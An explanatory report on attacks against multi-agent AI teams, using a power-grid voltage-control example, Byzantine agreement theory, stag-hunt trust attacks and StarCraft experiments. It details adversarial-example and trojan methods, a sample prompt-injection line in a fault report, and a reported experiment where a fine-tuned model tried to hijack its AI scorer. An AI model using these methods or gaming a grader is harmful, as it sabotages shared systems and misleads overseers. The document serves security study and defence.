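# How malicious actors could destabilise multi-agent AI systems with adversarial examples, trojans, out-of-distribution inputs and cyber attacks

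## Multi-agent AI systems, their attackers and the four kinds of attack

A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents that make their own decisions and affect one another through messages or a shared environment. Researchers have trained such systems, mostly in simulation, to steer drone swarms, time traffic signals and regulate voltage on power grids. Software companies sell coding assistants in which one AI model hands parts of a job to others. In most of these systems, the agents are meant to cooperate, and the designers judge their joint result.

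Attackers can also exploit cooperation. Each member acts on what the others do or report, so a fault in one part of the system can cause a failure in another. An attacker may be able to make the joint task fail by corrupting only one member or sensor, or without corrupting any member.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model respond wrongly. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model before use and that a chosen trigger activates. An out-of-distribution input is a situation unlike those in the system's training, including unfamiliar behaviour by a partner. A cyber attack disrupts, or gains unauthorised access to, the computers, accounts, channels or stored data that the agents depend on.

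### Two ways to build a team

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that rewarded actions become more likely. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together from one shared reward. Amato's *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) sets out the standard mathematical model. At each step the world is in a state s, and agent i receives a partial observation oᵢ of it. The agent then chooses an action aᵢ based on what it has observed and done so far. The agents' combined actions move the world to a new state and produce the shared reward R(s, a). A joint policy gives each agent a rule for choosing actions, and the best joint policy has the highest expected total reward. Finding it exactly is infeasible for most real problems because the difficulty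 grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case, so developers settle for policies learned from a sample of experience, often in a simulator.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach to cooperative teams. During training, a component called a critic can take the full state and every agent's actions as input, and it estimates how good the joint action was. After training, the developers drop the critic, and each agent acts on its local observations plus whatever communication the design allows. This matters for security because the team then operates without the only component that had an overview, and because each agent has learned to respond only to honest partners, unless the developers included hostile ones in training.

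In a language-model team, by contrast, the agents are built on language models and pass each other messages, files or permissions. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a single agent as a loop in which it retrieves relevant material from memory, reasons and plans, acts through an external tool such as a search engine or a code runner, and stores the result. In a team, the output of one agent's loop becomes the input of another's. A team's topology is the pattern of which agents can communicate with each other. In the centralised topology, which *InconLens* (2026) lists among the most widely used, an agent called the orchestrator splits the user's request into subtasks, assigns them to worker agents, monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change course or stop.

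Other teams coordinate through a shared workspace that several agents read and write. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) points out that in programming work the agents share the code repository as well as messages, and that products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex increasingly delegate work to subagents. So while a language-model team is running, its orchestrator or workspace holds a rough overview of the work. This helps the agents coordinate but also gives an attacker an obvious target.

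### A running example: keeping voltage steady

Power grids can illustrate all four attacks. Rooftop solar panels send electricity back into local networks that were built to deliver it to customers, which can raise the voltage too high on sunny days. Heavy demand at night can pull it too low. Each set of panels connects to the network through an inverter, which can also inject or absorb reactive power (the part of AC power that does no net work but shifts the voltage).

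*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a problem for a team of agents. Each inverter is an agent that receives measurements of the loads, solar output and voltages in its own region and decides how much reactive power to inject or absorb. All the agents share one reward, which falls when voltages anywhere on the network stray from their target and falls slightly with each unit of reactive power the team uses. The aim is to keep the voltage at every point between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. The simulated networks, built from public data, have between 6 and 38 agents.

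An attacker could exploit two features of this set-up. The voltage at each point depends on the power at every other point, though less so with distance, so one inverter's mistake also affects the voltage at its neighbours. The agents also rely on the company that owns the network to collect their measurements. It sends the full set for a region to every agent there, so a single falsified feed could mislead the whole region at once.

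The stakes are moderate. Wang and colleagues chose voltage control partly because it tolerates error better than other grid tasks, and voltage can go outside its limits without necessarily causing a blackout. Suppose the grid company also runs the other kind of team, made up of language-model agents, in its control room. An orchestrator receives an instruction to keep a district's voltage within limits during tomorrow's maintenance. It has one agent read the fault reports, another forecast demand, and a third draft new settings for the inverters.

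### How each attack would enter

Adversarial examples attack a system through its inputs. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) gives a definition that fits the grid well. The attacker intercepts sensor data on its way to some of the agents, so that agent i receives sᵢ + δᵢ instead of the true reading sᵢ. The attacker can change the readings of only a limited number of agents, and the size of each change δᵢ cannot exceed ε. The trained policies stay the same. The change is dangerous because the attacker computes the direction in which a small error does the most harm. In a white-box attack, the attacker can do this directly using the victim model's internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and must rely on other information, such as how the model responds.

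*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) measures the effect on a simulated network, although with one central controller rather than a team. With true readings, there were 650 voltage violations. A one-step white-box attack on the readings raised the count to 3,000, and a stronger attack that refined the error over 20 steps raised it to 5,437. The attacks could change a reading by at most 0.1. If that figure is on the same scale as the voltages, it is twice the 5% deviation that grid operators usually allow, which is more than a slight alteration.

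An attacker has to put a trojan into the model before the team starts work. Suppose a contractor trains the inverters' policies and secretly teaches one of them to misbehave after an odd but harmless-looking sequence of voltages. The inverter passes every acceptance test because no test includes that sequence. When the sequence appears months later, the inverter injects reactive power when it should absorb it. In ordinary computer security, a trojan is a malicious program disguised as a useful one, but here the word means learned behaviour stored in the model's parameters, so there need not be a separate program for a virus scanner to find.

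An attacker can create an out-of-distribution input by changing the situation the system faces, without tampering with the sensor readings or the model. Someone who controls several thousand electric-car chargers could switch them on and off together and produce a pattern of demand that was not in the training data. Every sensor reading would still be accurate. A freak storm could also produce an unfamiliar pattern with no attacker involved, which is one reason this class of attack is hard to police.

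Other agents can also create unfamiliar situations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) names their actions and adaptations as a key cause of such situations, and argues that generalisation is especially hard for agents in groups because others can behave in so many ways. An attacker can exploit this by training its own agent to follow an adversarial policy, a way of acting that makes other agents fail without directly altering their inputs. On the grid, a homeowner's inverter could run such a policy.

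Cyber attacks target the computers and networks that the AI depends on, and the AI itself may work as designed throughout. An intruder on the grid company's server could block the measurements, replay yesterday's, or use an operator's stolen password to send settings straight to the inverters. The intruder could also rewrite the notes that the control room's language-model agents keep in shared memory, or take control of one agent and make it report different voltages to different neighbours. Computer scientists call arbitrary behaviour by part of a system, including conflicting reports like these, a Byzantine fault.

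### Where the kinds overlap

In practice, the four kinds of attack overlap. Zhu and colleagues' attacker has to intercept sensor data before adding error to it, which on a real grid would normally take a break-in. Chung and Zhang call their altered readings cyber attacks. An altered reading can be both a cyber attack and an adversarial example, because the intrusion delivers it and the model's sensitivity to it causes the damage. Stealing a copy of a model's parameters gives an attacker who had only black-box access the knowledge needed for a white-box attack. An attacker can also plant a trojan by breaking into the contractor's office and either swapping the finished model or corrupting the data that will train it. Timing doesn't distinguish cyber attacks from the other kinds either, since they can happen before the system goes into use or while it is in use.

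Prompt injection is hard to place among the four kinds of attack. An attacker plants text in what a language model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. In the control room, this might be a line in a fault report instructing whoever processes the report to mark all inverter settings as approved. Like an adversarial example, the planted text enters through the input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. But it doesn't have to be subtle, and can be a plain English sentence that any human reader would notice. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its working material in the same stream of text. The ceiling ε, which defines how strong an attack on sensor readings may be, has no natural counterpart for prompt injection. If the planted line is stored in shared memory and does nothing until a later task retrieves it, it behaves much like a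 trojan, except that it is hidden in the memory store rather than in the model.

One way to tell the classes apart is to ask which repair would have stopped the attack. An authenticated link between sensor and inverter would stop the interceptor, but not the car chargers or the contractor's hidden trigger.

### Who might attack, and with what access

States, companies and hackers could each use all four methods. They have different goals and would start their attacks from different places, and the starting place is more useful for a defender to know.

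| Attacker | What it typically wants | Access it could have |
|---|---|---|
| State | To disrupt a rival's infrastructure or forces, to spy, or to keep a hidden foothold for a later crisis | Intelligence services that can break into networks and steal models; pressure on domestic suppliers of equipment and software; years of patience |
| Company | A competitor's data or failure; better results for its own agents where several firms' agents meet | Lawful access as supplier, customer or partner; its own agents already inside the group |
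| Hacker (criminal, activist or hobbyist) | Ransom, theft, publicity or amusement | Public inputs such as web pages, emails and shared code; stolen passwords; freely downloadable models to practise on |

The rows describe motives and opportunities, not a count of incidents. They also overlap, since states hire hackers. Hammond and colleagues link the rise in cyber threats partly to the spread of commercial hacking tools, which let other attackers buy some of the capabilities that states have.

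An attacker's access probably matters more than its identity. In the grid example, a foreign intelligence service would have to gain access, while the firm that makes the inverters and sends out their software updates already has it. Much of the published research assumes white-box access, which Zhu and colleagues defend as a way to audit the worst case. Anyone, not only a state, can have white-box access to a model whose developer has published its parameters.

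### Destabilisation, robustness and resilience

An attacker destabilises a group of agents by making it stop cooperating or fail at its joint task. Causing one agent to err is not enough. If one inverter misbehaves and its neighbours compensate, for example, the group has coped with the error. The attacker has destabilised the group if the neighbours overcorrect and then respond to each other's corrections, so that the whole district drifts out of limits.

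Hammond and colleagues also use the term "destabilising dynamics", but more broadly, for effects that need no attacker, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another. Their example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to later studies, trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. An attacker may sometimes only need to set off an existing feedback loop.

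Robustness is how much performance a system keeps during a disturbance, and resilience is how well it recovers afterwards. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise research on trained teams for often treating the two as one. In their example of a city's power grid hit by an earthquake, robustness is the share of supply that stays on, and resilience is the grid's ability to stabilise and resume operation afterwards.

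Their formal definitions are short. Call a team's joint policy π. Its ordinary score is the expected sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the shared reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. To measure robustness, Li and colleagues compute the same sum while a disturbance u acts on the team, and average over a set U of possible disturbances. To measure resilience, they start the team in a state caused by a disturbance, remove the disturbance, and compute the sum from there. A team can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Some policies recover from almost any bad starting position but perform badly under constant small errors in their observations. Others tolerate constant errors but cannot recover from an unusual state, often because they were rarely in one during training.

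Ordinary training maximises only J, and a high J does not imply a high score on either of the other two quantities. Good cooperation in ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence of how the agents will behave under attack. The robustness score is also limited because it is an average over a set U of disturbances that the tester chose, while an attacker will look for the worst disturbance in U or for one that the tester left out.

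### Where the concern comes from

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field to help people and machines improve their joint welfare, organised around four abilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. It listed robustness among existing research programmes, alongside safety, fairness and interpretability, and proposed adding cooperation to them. The dangers in its introduction come mostly from skilled cooperators, who might exclude or coerce others, rather than from attackers. That was a reasonable way to launch a field, but it left unclear whether the robustness of cooperation itself belonged to research on robustness or to research on cooperation.

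Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, addressed this gap in February 2025. They describe three ways groups of agents can fail: miscoordination (the agents share a goal but fail to cooperate), conflict (their goals differ), and collusion (their cooperation is unwanted, as in price-fixing). They list seven factors that can cause these failures. The last is multi-agent security, a term they credit to 2023 work led by Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford. They define it as protecting networks of varied agents, and the systems those agents interact with, against weaknesses that emerge specifically when many agents interact.

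Hammond and colleagues list six threats, three of which involve agents used as weapons. Swarms of weak agents can overwhelm a target, much as floods of traffic from many computers already overwhelm websites. Agents with different strengths can get round safeguards together. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, a capable but cautious model and a weaker one without safeguards together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with under 3% for either alone. Many agents at once can also deceive people on a large scale.

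The other three entries concern agents as victims and bear directly on destabilisation. An agent that acts for a person or firm gives attackers a new way to reach that person or firm, and they may use it to thwart cooperation. A local breach can cascade through a network in which it is hard to tell which component has failed. Some attacks, such as messages hidden inside innocent text, may be undetectable in principle. Hammond and colleagues warn that these could "rapidly destabilise cooperation", because trust in a group often depends on being able to notice and punish hostile acts.

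Most of these claims rested on analogy and early results. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment for the security chapter, and its results are suggestive. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a model that is now old and weak, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, and sometimes obtained a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried when told that the scorer was human. So one agent can attack another without being told to, at least after training on text that mentions the method. The 4% figure does not measure how often agents in use do this.

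Hammond and colleagues also allow that designers could instead use the number of agents to make a group more fault-tolerant than any single system. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the work, said that most of the dynamics the work described had not yet emerged and that groups of AI agents were still relatively rare. The second remark is already out of date, because ordinary programming tools now delegate to subagents.

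Multi-agent security has since become a research field. One of its premises is that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe in isolation. How much a few bad agents can harm the rest of a group is still an open question. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in an undated call for proposals titled *Multi-Agent Security*, asks for work on how well cooperation survives "the injection of a small number of malicious agents" or the corruption of key data.

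## What theory predicts about groups with corrupted members

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many malicious members one simple kind of group can tolerate. It describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, and the loyal generals must agree on a common plan whatever the traitors do. The generals stand for computers, and the traitors for computers that have failed or that an attacker controls.

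### Why seven members can tolerate two liars

Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a single order. One general, the commander, sends "attack" or "retreat" to the others, his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The messages carry no signatures, so a traitor can tell different people different things and lie about what he heard.

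A commander and two lieutenants cannot reliably coordinate if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent conflicting orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives "retreat" from the commander has to retreat, whatever the other lieutenant reports. So a treacherous commander can make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things by sending "attack" to one and "retreat" to the other.

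The same limit applies to larger groups. If six generals could tolerate two traitors, then three generals could tolerate one by each playing the parts of two of the six. Three generals cannot tolerate one traitor, so six cannot tolerate two. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, so it needs at least seven members to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three.

Lamport and colleagues also give a procedure that works whenever the group has 3f + 1 members. With four generals, one of them a traitor, the commander sends his order, the lieutenants tell each other what they received, and each follows the majority of the three values he now holds. With more traitors, the lieutenants have to repeat the relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. With seven generals, two of them traitors, the last round alone takes 120 messages per order. Agreeing on a time of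 attack to within ten minutes takes just as many loyal generals as exact agreement does, so inverters that had to agree on a voltage setting to within some tolerance would face the same bound.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of language-model teams, illustrates the bound with three malicious agents among seven. This group has lost its guarantee, but it will not necessarily fail. Any procedure that the four honest agents might follow using unsigned messages fails against some pattern of lies, but the attacker still has to find that pattern.

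Signatures make the problem much easier. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed, a commander who sends two different orders is caught, because the lieutenants pass the orders on and soon hold both, each with his signature. They then apply the same fallback rule, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures the loyal generals can agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), sets a stricter requirement of 2f + 1 members to tolerate f liars, so seven members with signatures can tolerate three. This requirement is stricter because reaching a good decision by vote is harder than agreeing on what one member said. Honest voters must outnumber the liars even when votes are signed.

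### Why the bound fits AI agents badly

Results like these assume only a limit on the number of faulty members, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out. They don't assume that members fail independently, although critics sometimes object that they do, and the faulty members can collude freely. With AI agents, however, a single cause can push the number of faulty members past the limit. If seven agents are copies of one model, a trojan in that model is in all seven, and an input that fools one will probably fool the rest.

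*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses groups of AI agents that approve actions by signing them. In its example, several AI reviewers follow the voting rules but wrongly approve giving a read-only account the power to change a live system. Suppose a group has seven members, up to two of whom may be liars, and an action needs five signatures. Any two sets of five share at least three members, at least one of whom is honest. The rules forbid that member from signing two conflicting decisions, so the group can't approve both. But it can still approve a bad action if three honest members share a blind spot and endorse it, because the two liars can supply the missing signatures. To rule this out, the number of signatures required must exceed f + e, where f is the maximum number of liars and e is the largest number of honest members who might wrongly endorse the same action. Adding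 copies of the same agent doesn't solve the problem. If a shared flaw makes all the copies approve a bad action together 1% of the time, and they have enough votes to pass it, the group approves bad actions at least 1% of the time, whatever its size.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same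 one. These errors were accidental, but an attacker can search for questions that many models get wrong together.

The generals' problem also assumes a fixed number of members, but many proposed networks of agents let anyone join or let agents create new agents. A group of 100 can tolerate 33 liars. If an attacker registers 50 new agents, the group grows to 150 and can tolerate only 49. Yang and colleagues conclude that a claim about the tolerable fraction of liars is incomplete without a definition of who counts as a member. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the number of corrupted agents can grow during operation. It also objects that the classical theory requires predictable agents. The objection holds only for the honest members, who must carry out the procedure correctly every time; the liars may do anything.

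The theory also doesn't cover messages that are true but selective. Suppose the agent that reads fault reports in the grid company's control room receives forty and passes on only the three that suggest a transformer is about to fail. The reports are genuine, the agent signs its summary, and every other agent receives the same version. No member has broken a rule, but the group may still shut down a healthy transformer. Lamport and colleagues acknowledged this limit, noting that their procedures ensure that all the honest machines use the same input, even if it is meaningless.

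Agreement also depends on which members can communicate directly. No procedure can guarantee agreement between two honest members who can reach each other only through corrupted ones. If workers communicate only through an orchestrator, corrupting the orchestrator is therefore enough to prevent any guarantee of agreement, however many workers are honest. Signatures would stop the orchestrator from altering the workers' messages, but it could still withhold them.

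### Trust as a target

The attacks described so far require the attacker to control at least one member or something the members share. An attacker can also stop a group from cooperating by making its members doubt each other. Game theorists study this kind of doubt with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch something smaller alone.

Suppose two households own neighbouring inverters. If both inverters help to hold the voltage down, both households can sell all their solar power, which is worth 4 to each. If only one helps, the voltage still rises and that inverter's safety switch disconnects it, so its household earns 0. Either household can instead limit its own output, which is worth 3 whatever the neighbour does.

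| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Household cooperates | 4 (R) | 0 (S) |
| Household plays safe | 3 (T) | 3 (P) |

In the standard notation, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the "punishment" for mutual defection, S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone, and T the "temptation" payoff for defecting on a cooperator. Here, playing safe counts as defecting. If the neighbour cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 4p on average and playing safe yields 3, so cooperation is worthwhile only if p is at least 75%.

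Cooperation in larger teams requires more confidence in each member. In a team of five where all must cooperate, each member depends on four others. If each of them cooperates independently with probability p, the chance that all four do is p⁴, which reaches the break-even level of 75% only when p is about 93%. In a team of twenty, p must be about 98.5%. If each member of the five-person team expects each of the others to cooperate 95% of the time, cooperating is worth about 3.26, which is better than playing safe. An attacker who lowers that expectation to 92%, perhaps by delaying a few messages or faking one failure, reduces the value to about 2.87. Every member then does better by playing safe, so cooperation ends even though the attacker controls none of them.

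*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), which applied such games to learning agents, gives the general conditions for a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and taking turns to exploit each other (2R > T + S). Agents must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The inverter example involves fear (P = 3, S = 0) but not greed (T = 3, R = 4).

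An attacker who makes partners look like defectors works on the fear inequality. Cooperation is worthwhile when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is the expected gain from cooperating with a cooperator, and the right side is the expected loss from cooperating with a defector. Lowering p gives more weight to the gap between P and S without changing any payoff. An attacker who can make failed cooperation more harmful can also widen that gap. If a failed attempt damaged the inverter, lowering S to −5, cooperation would require an 89% reliable neighbour even in the two-household version.

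Cooperation may not return once the attacker has gone, in which case the group has poor resilience as well as poor robustness. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* notes that a single round of the stag hunt has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When everyone is defecting, an agent that cooperates alone earns 0, so no agent has a reason to cooperate first.

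This fragility depends on the payoffs. If playing safe were worth only 1, members of the five-agent team would keep cooperating as long as each partner was at least 71% reliable, so an attacker would have to damage their trust far more. The attacker would also gain more by succeeding, because each member would lose 3 instead of 1. Cooperation is therefore easiest to break when members have a good alternative, but they also lose least in that case.

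Doubt does seem to affect language-model agents. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 50. In some runs, the instructions warned that malicious agents might be present, and in others they said that everyone was honest. Neither set of runs included any malicious agents. Groups built on the larger of two Qwen3 models reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% with the assurance, and the assured groups took about half as long. The agents had nothing to gain or lose, so this was not a stag hunt, and both models were small. The result suggests that warning agents about malicious members can make agreement harder even when there are none.

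### Why averaging does not protect a large group

Independent errors tend to cancel out in a large group. Suppose the grid company estimates a district's voltage by averaging N meters, each with an independent error of typical size e. Some errors are positive and some negative, so the typical error of the average is only e/√N. With N = 100 and e = 0.05, that is 0.005.

If an attacker pushes every reading down by 0.05, the errors don't cancel, and the average is also 0.05 too low, however many meters there are. That error equals the maximum permitted deviation from the nominal voltage. A true value of 1.09 would appear as 1.04, which is within limits, and no single meter would look less accurate than usual.

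Partly shared errors fall in between. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) works this out for votes, and the same algebra applies to meters. If ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors, the typical error of the average is

e × √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

With a correlation of 0.1, the 100 meters have a typical error of about 0.017, over three times the figure for independent errors. A million meters would still have a typical error of about 0.016.

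The attacker needs a way to reach all the meters, such as a software update or a shared data feed. If it can alter only 10 of the 100, by 0.05 each, it moves the average by 0.005, which is no more than ordinary noise. But if the size of the errors is unlimited, one meter that is wrong by 5 shifts the average as much as a hundred that are each wrong by 0.05. The median (the middle reading) barely moves in response to a single extreme value, but it does shift when all the readings shift together.

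*Decentralized Multi-Agent Swarms for Autonomous Grid Security in Industrial IoT* (2026) reports that a group of agents guarding industrial equipment stayed above 95% accuracy with 30% of its members corrupted. However, the corrupted members voted at random, so their errors tended to cancel out. The paper acknowledges that members that coordinated their votes might do more harm.

### The case for redundancy

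Several agents can still be safer than one. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote among them is right 97.2% of the time. With a single agent, an attacker also has to compromise only that agent. Real agents do not err independently, so the comparison depends on how much of the benefit of voting remains.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately had made many of the same mistakes. This time AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of a missile-launch program, using different models and programming languages, and the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Taking the majority vote of three versions still cut the average number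 of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

Voting can also make a group less accurate than its best member, even when the group beats its average member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, so that answer often won the vote.

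*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) argues for running one model many times in parallel instead of letting it think for longer, and gives a condition for when this redundancy helps. With enough parallel attempts, voting does better if the rate at which the attempts fail together is lower than the error rate that remains however long a single agent thinks. He and Yu treat diversity the same way, giving a different brand of model no credit in their thresholds unless measurement shows that it makes joint failure rarer.

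Ron and colleagues drew their inputs at random, but an attacker would choose them deliberately. The shared failures in their experiment came from a few recurring bugs, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. An attacker who found one of those bugs could trigger it every time, causing the faulty versions to outvote the sound ones. Redundancy is therefore better evidence of safety against accidents than against attackers, unless the testers search for shared failures as hard as an attacker would.

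In some tasks, groups do better than the Byzantine bound might suggest. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language models kept their agreement on school mathematics problems with as many as six of seven members malicious. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst possible liars and assumes that loyal generals cannot check an order for themselves. An agent that can solve a mathematics problem itself can check the other members' answers and ignore the wrong ones.

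### What the models leave out

Procedures for the Byzantine generals problem need a known limit on how long a message can take, so that members can tell when one is missing. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) recounts that without any such limit, no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement if even one member is faulty. Designers can impose a deadline, but a language-model agent may take seconds or many minutes over a task, and under a strict deadline the group would treat slow honest agents as faulty. An attacker could exploit this by slowing honest agents down.

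The stag hunt assumes agents that estimate their partners' reliability and compare payoffs. Agents trained on one shared reward usually do neither. They repeat what worked in training. They may keep cooperating with a partner that has clearly turned against them, or stop cooperating because of a change unrelated to trust. The game fits better where agents act for different owners, as the inverters do here.

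Honest members are also less dependable than the theory requires. The theory assumes that a loyal general always follows the procedure, but in Berdoz and colleagues' experiments, across both models and both sets of instructions, only 41.6% of groups with no malicious members reached valid agreement. Most of the rest ran out of time rather than settling on a bad value. An attacker who wants only to stop such a group from deciding therefore has less to do, since the group often fails to decide on its own.

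Perhaps the theory's most important omission is that a message can corrupt the agent that receives it. In the theory, a traitor can deceive a loyal general but cannot turn him into a traitor, so the number of traitors, f, stays the same. A language-model agent that reads a planted instruction may start working for the attacker and pass the instruction on, so f can grow with every round of messages. Experiments have tested attacks that spread between agents.

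## Experiments with adversarial examples in simulated teams

Results on Byzantine faults take the number of corrupted agents as given. An attacker can corrupt an agent by using adversarial examples to alter the agent's observations. Researchers have tested this mostly in video games and simple simulated worlds, where they can compare hundreds of games with altered observations to hundreds without.

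### Finding the harmful direction

A trained agent typically scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score. The scores depend on the agent's observation, a list of numbers called features, such as the distance to each nearby object. The gradient of a score gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature increases. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient to learn which way to change each feature to raise or lower a score.

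The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of these entries. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to teams. Let a* be the action an agent would choose after observing s, and let Q(s, a*) be the score of that action. The attacker replaces s with

s − ε × sign(∇ₛ Q(s, a*))

Every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, in whichever direction lowers the score. No single feature changes much, but the effects on the score add up.

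Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 96 features, and each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every feature by 0.05 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 96 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.48. If the features moved by 0.05 in random directions, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically shift by √96 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.05. For the same reason, the errors an attacker had lined up across the grid company's hundred meters did not average out. If the agent's best action led by 0.3 and the other scores stayed the same, the attack would change the agent's choice, but random noise almost never would. A tester who adds random noise to an agent's sensors and sees no harm therefore has little evidence about how the agent would respond to an attack.

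Real networks are not linear, so the gradient is accurate only for small changes. Attackers therefore often take several smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and trim the total change back to ε. Chung and Zhang's 20-step attack on voltage readings worked this way.

Guo, Chen and colleagues tested the one-step method in StarCraft II, a war game that researchers use as a standard test of teamwork. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, and the team must destroy a squad run by the game's own program. When the attack altered the whole team's observations with ε at 0.05, the win rate of teams trained with QMIX, a widely used method, fell from 97% to 9% on one map and from 100% to 0% on another. Teams trained with MAPPO, another popular method, fell from 100% on both maps to 66% and 31%. These figures are rough because each comes from only 32 games. All four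 teams had won nearly every game in ordinary play, so their earlier win rates could not be used to predict which would hold up better under attack.

### Misleading one member

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already tested whether misleading a single team member would be enough. They describe their work as the first study of attacks on cooperative learning agents. Their team, trained with QMIX, had two Stalker units and three Zealot units and faced an identical squad. The attacker could alter only what one Stalker observed.

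Lin and colleagues give several reasons why following the gradient of the team's reward is a poor way for an attacker to lower it. QMIX trains a network to estimate that reward, but the training assumes that every member takes its highest-rated action, so the estimates are poor when one member doesn't. The estimate also involves taking the maximum of several scores, which blocks the usual gradient calculation. Finally, making an agent choose wrongly isn't enough, because a wrong move may not lower the team's long-run reward.

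The attack therefore has two steps. In the first, the attacker gives control of the Stalker to a new policy and trains it by reinforcement learning to minimise the team's total reward, while the other four members behave as usual. This requires playing many games with the team, but doesn't require the agents' parameters. In the second step, the attacker returns control to the Stalker's original policy and alters the Stalker's observation until it chooses the action that the new policy would take.

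The second step does need the victim's parameters, and it is harder than the linear example suggests. Changing a feature such as the unit's own health tends to move the scores of all actions together, so it lowers the best action's score without raising another action above it. Lin and colleagues therefore searched for pairs of features whose joint change would raise the target action's score and lower the rest. They started with small changes and enlarged them if the Stalker did not switch to the target action. They also penalised the first-step policy for recommending actions that scored far below the Stalker's highest-scoring action, since these were the hardest to induce.

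The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its reward fell from 20 to 9.4. A team earns some reward for damaging enemies even when it loses. Controlling the Stalker directly did almost exactly the same harm. In replays, the misled Stalker left its team at the start, hid until the others were almost beaten, then walked towards the enemy and usually died.

The altered features ranged from −1 to 1, and the total change averaged 8.3 across all 96, or about 0.09 each. The attack may have been easier to notice than this average suggests, because the method changes two features at a time and so probably concentrated the change in a few of them. Smaller steps also worked less reliably. When Lin and colleagues fixed the step size at 0.1, the team still won 81% of games against the version that aimed for the most harmful actions, but only 2% against a cruder version that aimed for the actions the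 Stalker itself rated worst.

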